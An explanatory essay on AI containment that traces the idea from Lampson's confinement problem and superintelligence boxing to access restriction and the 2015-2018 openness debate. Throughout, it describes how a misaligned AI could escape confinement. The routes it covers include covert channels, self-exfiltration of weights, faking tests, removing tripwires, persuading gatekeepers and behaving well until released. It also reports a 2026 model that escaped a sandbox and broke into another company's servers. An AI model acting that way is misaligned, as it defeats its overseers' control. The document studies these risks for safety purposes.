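# How AI containment changed from confining the machine to keeping people out

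## What an AI barrier can be built to stop

AI containment is the use of barriers to limit the harm that can come from an AI system. The barrier may be a computer with no internet connection, a list of approved customers, a guarded server room or a ban on exports. People have used the word for two tasks. Writers who feared a hostile machine wanted a barrier around the machine. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "containment" for whatever stops an unsafe AI from faking its test results, hiding copies of itself in other devices or hacking computers on the internet, and treats "boxing" and "confinement" as synonyms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research institute RAND, examines how AI companies could keep their research know-how from outsiders. RAND found such know-how far harder to "contain" than a model,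 because it is spread over code, documents and people's heads.

Confinement, or boxing, limits what an AI system can reach or affect, on the assumption that the system itself may be dangerous. Access restriction limits which people can use, copy or study the system, on the assumption that they may be dangerous. Early writing on AI risk used "containment" to mean confinement. AI developers and governments later applied the word, and often the same kind of barrier, to access restriction. Interest in confinement returned in 2026 after models got out of their test environments. Why did the emphasis move, if it did, and which dangers does each barrier fail to stop?

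### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers train the model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until the outputs improve. The final numbers are the model weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. For anyone building a barrier, it matters more that weights are data in files, and that whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it.

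Most users never receive the weights. The developer keeps them on servers it owns or rents and sells access to the model as a hosted service. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the server runs the model on it and returns the answer. Often the customer's own software sends the request through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program can call on another. Providing a model through a service the developer controls, while withholding the weights, is called structured access. It lets the developer check who is making a request, refuse it, keep a log and close an account.

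An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, allows none of that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the model's safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The paper came out of a May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries.

A model by itself only produces output. A line of text that would delete a file does nothing until another program executes it. Developers create an AI agent by connecting a model to programs that execute its output, so that it can work through a task of many steps, create files, act on websites or hand work to other agents with little human oversight. They usually limit an agent by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to restrict what a program can affect. Casper and Mindermann list sandboxing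 among the research priorities for agents in ordinary economic use, "so mistakes stay contained", and do not suggest that the agent is hostile. Developers also test models in sandboxes. In *What went wrong*, a CNN report on a sandbox escape, Gold (2026) notes that companies often remove a model's safety guardrails inside the sandbox to measure everything it can do. The version in the sandbox may therefore be more dangerous than any that customers use.

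### Threat models

Judging a barrier requires a threat model, which describes who or what might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. The idea comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system, an environment or a piece of data.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) defines its attacker with unusual precision. The attacker is an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking group, and it wants the weights of a language model. It has already broken into the server that answers customers, where it can read the weights unencrypted. The hard part is getting them out of the data centre, because weights are enormous compared with the customer records that hackers usually steal. So the group opens fake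 customer accounts and carries information out through the model's responses. Part of the weights is worth far less to it than the whole. The threat model leaves out hardware defences and distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities, and it requires no break-in.

Much about a barrier's design depends on who the attacker is. Babcock and colleagues treat the AI as the attacker. They ask what goals it might have, such as preserving itself or acquiring resources, and how good it might be at finding security holes. It doesn't need to break in, because the developer has put it inside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, sort the risks of advanced AI by who the attacker is. In misuse, "the user is an adversary", and in misalignment, "the AI is an adversary".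 They separate the two because the countermeasures differ.

To describe the barrier itself, ask three questions. Whom or what does it hold back? What must not cross it? Who operates it?

### One server, one firewall

Suppose a model runs on a server whose only internet connection passes through a firewall, a program that lets some connections through and drops the rest. The developer, who operates the firewall, writes a rule that accepts an incoming request only if it carries the key of a customer in good standing. This rule is access restriction, because it keeps people out by blocking strangers' requests to use the model's abilities.

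Now suppose the developer writes a rule that lets the server answer customers' requests but not open outgoing connections. The model in this case is an agent that can run code, and the rule keeps it from reaching other companies' computers or sending a copy of its weights elsewhere. The cable, the firewall and the operator are the same as before, but this rule is confinement because it restricts the model.

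Neither rule can replace the other. An agent working for a legitimate customer can connect to any machine on the internet if only the incoming rule is in place. The outgoing rule alone still lets any stranger get help with malicious software, because the help comes in an ordinary answer, which that rule doesn't block.

Yet some rules guard against both people and the model. If the weights fill one terabyte and the developer caps traffic out of the server at ten gigabytes a day, copying them out takes 100 days, whether a burglar or the model does it. The cap alone does not show which of the two it was built to stop. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) refers to "a rogue human or AI" making an unauthorised copy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the paper quotes, covers both cases with the term "(self-)exfiltration".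 Exfiltration is getting data out of a place without permission, and self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to a place its developer does not control.

The developer operates the barrier in every case here. Whoever writes the firewall's rules can also suspend them, so the barrier does not stop the developer.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists separated the two tasks half a century ago, without AI in mind. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the vocabulary of the more familiar one, access control. The system authenticates a user, meaning it verifies who is making a request. It then looks for that user on an access control list, which names everyone allowed to use a given file or program. An administrator can grant this permission and later revoke it.

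Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, took that much as more or less solved and asked how to constrain a program that has already been given access. A customer wants to run a program that somebody else wrote, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data. A program that works out a tax bill, for example, has to read the customer's figures, and it could then pass them to its owner. Wrong answers are evidence that the service does its job badly, but a leak will generally leave no sign. An access control list can't prevent the leak, because the service is on the list. Lampson called the task of constraining a service so that it cannot leak data the "confinement problem".

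Lampson listed ways the service could leak data. The service can store the data until the service's owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file that the owner can open, or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also vary the speed of the whole machine in a pattern that a cooperating program reads. Lampson called changes in the machine's load a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all.

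The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because it would rule out even calls to the operating system, since some of those can leak information. He proposed looser rules instead. If a confined program calls a second program, the system must confine that one too, unless the customer trusts it. The customer decides everything that the service puts into the legitimate and covert channels, including the amount on the bill. The operating system enforces those decisions, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Enforcement may require substantial resources, and a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite, but doubted that anyone could rigorously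 identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

Much of this applies to AI. Lampson pointed out that the same program can run confined on one occasion and free on another. Likewise, a developer can confine a model during a test and run it freely in a product. Lampson also observed, before setting the matter aside, that the service needs protection from the customer, since it may be a proprietary program or have private data. An AI company worried about its weights is in the same position as that service.

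Lampson's confinement problem differs somewhat from that of AI. Lampson worried that the owner of a service might use its program to leak information. Writers on AI confinement suspect the program itself, and they fear what it may do as well as what it may leak.

### Five sources of harm

Barriers around AI have had to guard against five sources of harm: the model itself, a customer who misuses it, a thief, a rival developer or state, and the developer's own staff or leaders.

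The model is a danger when it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend. Definitions differ on how much the model must know. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment only when the AI knows its developer did not intend it, though they take "knows" very broadly, and they class unwitting harm as a mistake. The OpenAI model in Gold's report broke into another company's servers in pursuit of an ordinary aim, a good result on a cybersecurity test. The most extreme form of this danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer direct or stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control.

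Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, and a customer can do it without stealing the weights or breaking in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported that its model was misused for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Developers respond partly with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and partly by restricting access. A vetted-user tier combines the two by offering a version of a model, or a setting of its safeguards, only to approved people or organisations. A hospital's security team, for example, could then get help that the service refuses to the general public.

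The thieves who want a model's weights range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a study that its chief executive wrote with RAND. Delaney and colleagues point out that a thief with a copy can train away the model's safety measures and use it for large-scale harm.

A rival developer or state may also steal the model, but it has other ways to catch up. It can open an ordinary account and distil the model from its answers, or learn how the developer built it. RAND notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some research insights. The same study's reasons for guarding them are that disclosure could erode a technological lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. An eroded lead harms whoever held it, but whether it harms anyone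 else depends on what the rival then does.

Staff and leaders are inside most of these barriers because they operate them, and they get the strongest models first. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Delaney and colleagues report that developers typically use their most advanced systems this way for weeks or months before any release. Some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. An employee can misuse such a version, as a customer might, or steal its weights. Leaders are harder to restrain because they decide who gets access.

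These dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They expect that in such cases developers will still do best to start with the separate countermeasures against the human and the AI.

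## Confining a hostile superintelligence

Lampson worried about leaks from ordinary software, but the people who later applied confinement to AI had in mind a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. Their argument for expecting one came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Confining the machine appealed to people who wanted its inventions but doubted it would be docile.

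Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited the engineer Eric Drexler with a plan to surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared the machine to a prisoner locked in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A master who takes one minute to reply gives the prisoner almost two years to plan the next message. Vinge argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner in this example is only a fast human, and Vinge expected a truly superior mind to differ profoundly from a human one.

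The argument depends on the masters acting on the prisoner's advice. If they never do, the prisoner stays confined, but the masters gain nothing. Most later work on boxes looked for a level of contact that would make the machine useful without letting it escape.

### Building the box

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford, examined the Oracle AI, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. A shorter paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, described the precautions that developers could take with it.

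The paper's containment plan starts with physical isolation. The machine might sit inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker. Explosives could surround the cage, with a person standing by who is willing to detonate them. The machine would have no arms and ideally no control over anything with moving parts, so that it could not start manufacturing things. The paper recommends simple precautions over clever ones, because a superintelligence could conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs.

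Babcock and colleagues approached the problem from computer security and thought that disconnecting a machine from the internet would achieve less than people supposed. A disconnected machine could still falsify its tests, interfere with the software that monitors it or alter the hardware so that its changes persist. They also searched a public database of software flaws for the main sandboxing products. Every product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more would be found. (In 2026, models under test did get out of their sandboxes.) They recommended combining several dissimilar barriers, so that a bug in one would not be enough to let the machine escape.

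The next precaution is to limit the oracle's output. If it may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and a hundred answers carry about as much as twenty typed characters, which leaves little room for persuasion. If the operators let it state a probability to three significant figures, each answer carries nearly ten bits, as much as six of the three-way answers. But they may then need to ask fewer questions, so the looser rule is not always more dangerous. Limiting the oracle's input is harder. The oracle learns something about the people asking from every question, and they cannot know how much a superintelligence would infer.

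Restricting the machine to answering questions also leaves every action to people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI capability control*, defines an oracle as a question-answering system. An oracle might take questions in ordinary language and reply in text, or it might accept only yes/no questions.

The operators could reset the oracle to its original state after each run. A reset disrupts plans that need many conversations, because the oracle keeps no memory of earlier runs, but it does not stop a plan that each fresh copy would work out independently.

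The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk that year in which the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating AI inside whole simulated worlds. These worlds would have no input from outside and no "red pills", which in the film *The Matrix* let people leave the simulation they live in. The developers would watch the inhabitants, but the inhabitants must not see how the developers react. Chalmers set out the proposal in full in 2010 and added that it had a practical advantage, because simulating a whole world takes so much computing power that any intelligence explosion inside it would be slow, at least with the computers then expected.

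A human gatekeeper reads the oracle's output and decides whether to give it more access. The gatekeeper can check the oracle's honesty by asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then verifying a random sample of the answers. The gatekeeper has to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that recognised a test question could answer it truthfully and lie on the rest. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing a thousand answers. If all thousand were right, the gatekeeper could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the oracle's answers were wrong. That would be good evidence that the oracle is generally reliable, but a hostile oracle may need to lie only once, and the test would probably miss a single lie. If one of a million answers is a trap, a random sample of a thousand will miss it 999 times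 out of 1,000.

The same paper considers putting one question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then works only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if their designs and motives differ. The paper also considers honeypots, which are forbidden resources that developers leave within reach to see whether the machine takes them. It describes honeypots as important during early development but nearly useless later, because a superintelligence would recognise the trap.

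In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such measures capability control, because they limit what a machine can do. He distinguished them from motivation selection, which shapes the machine's goals. Capability control included boxing, incentives that make cooperation the machine's best option, deliberate limits on its intelligence or information, and tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect dangerous behaviour. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI with full control of its hardware could remove its tripwires, and wanted internal barriers to keep it from reaching them or learning what they were.

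### The AI-box experiments

All these precautions leave somebody with the power to open the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that a superintelligence would persuade that person to do so. People who favoured boxes kept replying that they could always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to settle the matter by playing the AI himself in a private text chat of at least two hours. He would pay the gatekeeper $10 if they had not let him out by the end.

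Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so that July for $20. Yudkowsky played the AI, and both let him out. The only agreed rules in these two games were secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol for later players and said he had followed its rules for the AI in both games.

Under the protocol, the AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not make real-world threats or offers, such as bribes. Within the story, the AI may promise the gatekeeper anything. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it deliberately. Typing the words of release by mistake does not count, nor does accepting a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character.

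Other rules favour the AI. A single gatekeeper has the sole power and the right to release it, and may not consult friends. The AI player decides the results of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one at once, and the gatekeeper cannot claim that it killed the patients. The AI player can also respond to a request for a week to think by saying that the week has passed.

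Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three releases in five games. He has never published the transcripts, and the protocol forbids either player to reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who read the winning argument would say it could never have worked on them, which they can't say without knowing the argument. He has disclosed only that his method involved no special trick.

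The games were prompted by people who said they couldn't imagine any words that would make them open the box. At least two people who took the bet opened it, even though they were only exchanging typed messages with a human. If the reports are honest, a person's firm resolve to refuse doesn't reliably keep the box closed.

Yudkowsky's five games are weak evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would fail, and he himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers were volunteers, and even with a random sample, three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The games also differed from a real case in ways that could make release more or less likely. A superintelligence should be more persuasive than Yudkowsky and could have months to work. But a real gatekeeper would believe that lives depended on the decision, while Russell stood to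 lose $10, and could also end the conversation or ask a colleague. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments relied on the fictional scenario, the rules or something that would work on a real gatekeeper.

Other people also played the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported winning as the AI and judged escape much easier than most people assume, but also found Yudkowsky's rules inadequate and changed them. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a first-hand account of losing to the AI player. Players have published some transcripts, but gatekeepers who won seem more willing to release theirs, so the public record tends to omit the games the AI won, which matter most. Yudkowsky suggested more realistic variants, such as requiring the AI to convince a majority of a committee, but said he didn't have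 time to run them.

### When an answer is the way out

Chalmers reached a similar conclusion without a game. An AI is useful only if it affects people, so they must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulated world. The observers can give the AI more access, so anything that influences them might free it. Chalmers noted that the AI would not even need to address them. If it had read enough human writing to model human psychology, it could get its observers to let it out through the behavior they were watching.

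Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from entering the box as well as leaving it. He thought developers should not talk with the AI or give it texts about people, and should even avoid quirks in the simulated world that hint at a designer. He still thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, and he called a truly leakproof box impossible or at least pointless.

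This is a strong argument against a box with a window, but it assumes that some sight or message would make the observers open the box. Even a mind that understands people perfectly can't find such a message if none exists, and a narrow channel allows fewer possible messages. A one-word answer such as "no" leaves much less room than an essay for an appeal to the reader's conscience, although a long series of such answers could still steer what people do.

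*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) took up Chalmers's problem and narrowed the communication channel as far as possible. It proposed letting people ask only "safe questions", which a human could answer without the machine's help. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the machine which to try first. The reply takes one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. If exactly one candidate works, a truthful reply saves a year and a half on average compared with tossing a coin. A lie delays the cure by three years compared with the truth, but doesn't prevent humanity from getting it.

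The protocol limits the damage because people designed both candidate cures and would test whichever one the machine picked. It also excludes most of what anyone would want from a superintelligence, since the machine can't propose a third cure or explain its choice. Operators who found its advice excellent would have good reason to allow gradually richer questions, and nothing in the protocol would stop them.

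A small channel can still allow serious harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends Lampson's problem to senders and receivers who act strategically and share some means of coordination. They can use a tiny leak to convey the one fact that matters most, so limiting the amount of information does not necessarily limit the worst harm it can do. One bit is enough to tell someone waiting outside whether to launch an attack. Yampolskiy's cancer question is safe because both possible replies are harmless, and keeping the reply short would not make it safe if either were harmful.

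Tighter isolation also makes a system harder for its developers to work with. Babcock and colleagues feared that researchers would break a vital part of a secure but awkward container to get their work done. They proposed light, medium and heavy grades of containment, so that developers could match the inconvenience to the risk. Only the heavy grade would limit the machine to messages too simple to manipulate anyone. But developers have to choose a grade before testing how capable the system is, and if they underestimate it, they will put a dangerous machine in a light container.

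### What the undecidability theorem proves

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors published a theorem that seems to rule out containment altogether. They based it on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

The new proof starts from a hypothetical perfect checker, which can tell whether running any program on a given input would harm people. Suppose a program Q first runs P, a harmless program that may or may not stop, and then does something harmful. Q reaches its harmful step if and only if P stops, so checking Q would reveal whether P stops. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

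The proof is correct, but it covers arbitrary programs, and a developer doesn't need a verdict on all of them. A checker can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and the developer can refuse to run any program in the last group. The theorem allows a checker that is never wrong when it answers "safe", as long as it sometimes answers "don't know". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that they can verify a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe. Verifying a superintelligence would be far harder because of the system's size and obscurity, and the theorem does not measure that difficulty.

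Real computers also differ from the idealised ones in the proof. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so its halting problem is solvable in principle, though far too slowly to be practical. An operator can also cut off any program after an hour.

The larger gap is between checking a program and confining it, because confinement doesn't require predicting what the program will do. A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection blocks it whatever the program computes, and if Q has no means of harming anybody, Q is harmless whether P stops or not. The theorem doesn't address whether a real box would hold, which depends on engineering and people. The theorem matters more for the oracle's output. If the oracle's answer is itself a complicated program, the gatekeeper has no general method for deciding whether it is safe to run. The gatekeeper can still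 refuse to run it, but the oracle is then less useful.

### Using a box that leaks

Few of these researchers expected a box to hold a superintelligence for good. Yampolskiy's 2011 protocol was meant to delay harm and give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Babcock and colleagues wanted a safe place for tests. In their view, a lasting solution would come from building the right properties into the AI, such as learning and promoting what people value, or helping its makers find and fix its faults. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but developers are unlikely to get them right at the first attempt and need somewhere to test for failures.

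Confinement is more promising for systems short of superintelligence. Chalmers thought that developers who avoided communication and exits could reasonably expect at least an initial period to study early systems without giving them control over anything. They could then release the benign ones in stages and keep the others isolated. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that even an imperfect box closes off some escape routes. For example, a well-built bunker prevents a machine from building its way out, though the machine might still persuade someone to release it. Turchin (2021) also considers boxing a poor solution alone but thinks it could stop some treacherous AIs when added to other measures. Turchin models the best possible confinement on nuclear power plants, which rely on several levels of defence.

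In a 2020 paper, Yampolskiy disputes the value of such half-measures. He describes capability control as a temporary measure at best, and holds that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". People either survive or they don't, but lowering the chance of catastrophe can still be worthwhile. A box that cuts the chance of escape during a test from one in ten to one in a hundred is worth having, provided the developers would have run the test anyway.

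Yampolskiy's warning has more force when a box encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. If each test carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of escape, a developer who runs a hundred independent tests faces a 63% chance of at least one escape. Adding barriers helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand only if their failures were unrelated. A machine that persuades an administrator to hand over the keys may get through all three at once.

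Imperfect confinement can also mislead developers about the machine they are confining. A hostile machine that understands its position has good reason to behave well until they release it, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of safety the more capable the machine is. Developers learn most from confining systems too weak to see through the test, which are also the easiest to confine.

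### The owner and the builder next door

Perfect confinement does not prevent misuse, because an oracle can still give harmful help in an ordinary answer. The person who asks for that help may be the oracle's owner, and the gatekeeper may work for the owner.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges in its introduction that owners could use oracles "in selfish or destructive ways", but the rest of the paper is about whether the oracles themselves pose a risk. One of its arguments for boxing overlooks misuse. If libertarians, communists and neo-Nazis each built an AI to act in the world, each group would have to give it different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper counts this agreement as an advantage because it makes a safe oracle much easier to specify. However, an oracle that met this specification would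 serve the neo-Nazis as faithfully as anyone else.

Yampolskiy's protocol comes closer to restricting the user, though only as a side effect. Its safe questions are ones people could have answered unaided, so the owner saves time but gains no new kind of power. Yampolskiy also suggested that a group of experts could review each question before it reaches the machine, to catch any that might let the machine leak information. The same experts could also reject a question about weapons. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom did address the danger posed by the owner, which a stronger box does not reduce. He warned that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else and that the operator might not use it for the common good.

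The other omission concerns people who build a superintelligence and don't box it, a problem Vinge had raised in 1993. He argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against superhuman machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also objected to building strict rules into the machine's mind, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and human competition would favour the more dangerous version. The same reasoning applies to a physical box, because a builder who skips it gets a machine that can take actions as well as answer questions.

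Chalmers acknowledged that commercial and military competition might lead builders to ignore such constraints, then largely set the matter aside to ask which constraints would be good in principle. When he discussed AI with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. The Oxford paper on oracles describes persuading the world to back off from AI research as unlikely to succeed. It gives this as a reason to study boxes, but does not work out what a box in one laboratory would achieve if another laboratory did not use one. Bostrom's book discusses races between rival projects at length, but in a chapter on strategy that comes after the one on capability control.

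Babcock and colleagues had the most practical response, which was to design a container that anybody could use. They could not know whether a company or a university would build the first human-level AI, or how large the team would be. They recommended publishing the container's code with instructions, testing it with common machine-learning tools, and asking working researchers what got in their way. This might win over builders who would skip confinement because it is a nuisance, but it offers nothing to those who would skip it because an unconfined machine can do more.

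## Withholding research and models, 2015 to 2019

Confining one's own AI does not protect against an unconfined AI that somebody else builds. A developer who fears such a machine can withhold research that would help others build it. Whether to do so became a practical question in December 2015, when a group including the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory that favored sharing research. OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world.

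The founders wanted to keep any single company or person from controlling a superhuman AI. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether an open one would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". He was already talking about containing people, but he proposed no barrier around them and expected the many owners of AI to keep the few bad ones in check.

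### The careless builder

The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought OpenAI was worried about the wrong person. A Dr. Evil who could use a superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem, which is getting such a machine to do what anybody wants. Alexander worried more about a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and discover the principles before anyone else. If he then publishes them, he loses his lead, because Dr. Amoral or anyone equally careless can download the plans and run the machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

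Dr. Amoral doesn't want to hurt anyone. Withholding research from him is access restriction, because it keeps a person from getting something, but it is meant to prevent harm from a machine that nobody controls.

Alexander granted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Many people would then have similar AIs, and no one owner could gain too much power. But he feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from animal-level to superhuman ability so sudden that there would never be a time when everybody had a useful AI. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons.

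He was less worried about concentrated power. He argued that governments break up monopolies, and that a company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for officials to react. In such a hard takeoff, publishing the research would be a mistake anyway. This is a weak point in the essay, because if AI improves very fast and still obeys its owner, secrecy gives that owner, which may be a government, the power that OpenAI's founders feared.

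In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander by calling for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Hibbard expected the scale of computing resources to matter for the first human-level AI. If it does, Dr. Amoral would need the computers as well as a download.

OpenAI's leaders were discussing the same essay in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded to the essay in an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces from the court record of a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Sutskever warned that somebody unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could use OpenAI's published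 work to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange while contesting Musk's claims. The exchange shows that within a month of the founding, two of the founders regarded openness about research as temporary. Sutskever described the builder as unscrupulous rather than careless like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, but he and Alexander both feared the machine that such a person would build.

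### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) distinguished two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

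Openness probably speeds up AI somewhat, because researchers can build on one another's work. Faster progress would bring the benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people now alive, since nearly 1% of them die each year. It would also leave less time to solve the control problem, and safety researchers would gain less than others from additional openness because they already tend to share their work. But an early superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. Bostrom considered all these effects fairly weak, since a little more openness would only modestly change when superintelligence arrives.

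He gave more weight to how openness affects a race. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working AI but needs six months to design and test its controls. With a nine-month lead, it can finish that work and still be first. If openness has cut the lead to two months, the leader must skip the work or let a possibly less careful rival overtake it. Safety measures that reduce performance create the same problem. Only a leader far ahead could accept, at least for a while, an AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

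Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, as OpenAI's founders hoped. Bostrom doubted that it would simply spread power more evenly. When everyone has the algorithms, whoever has the most computers has the advantage, which favours existing governments and wealthy companies. But if success depends on one last insight, openness helps small groups, because any of them could add it to what everyone already knows. Openness also makes it less likely that the world will have a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which Bostrom called a "singleton". He thought such an authority might be necessary if a technology such as cheap engineered microbes gave attackers a lasting advantage over defenders.

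Bostrom also did not accept that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and even a stable balance among them might not protect people. He compared people to the other hominid species, which gained little from competition among modern humans.

Openness could help with the control problem in one respect, because outsiders could help find faults. Developers quickly learn whether their system works but get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, even where a developer kept its code and science private.

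He also considered being open now and closed later, as Sutskever had proposed. If superintelligence is far away, most of what a developer publishes today will have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not committed itself to sharing AI's benefits, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to be open.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and his case against openness depends on what the leading developer does with its lead. A nine-month lead gives a developer time to install controls but no reason to do so. If the leader is amoral, publishing the research might let someone more careful catch up. Secrecy reduces the danger from the machine only if the people keeping the secret are more careful than the people they exclude, and every developer is likely to believe that it is more careful than its rivals.

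### Attackers and accidents in 2018

Writers on openness had so far imagined a future superintelligence. In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, research institutes and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered only deliberate attacks using technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. For example, criminals might automate the research that makes a fraudulent email convincing, terrorists might adapt commercial drones, and propagandists might produce fake videos. The authors expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and new ones possible.

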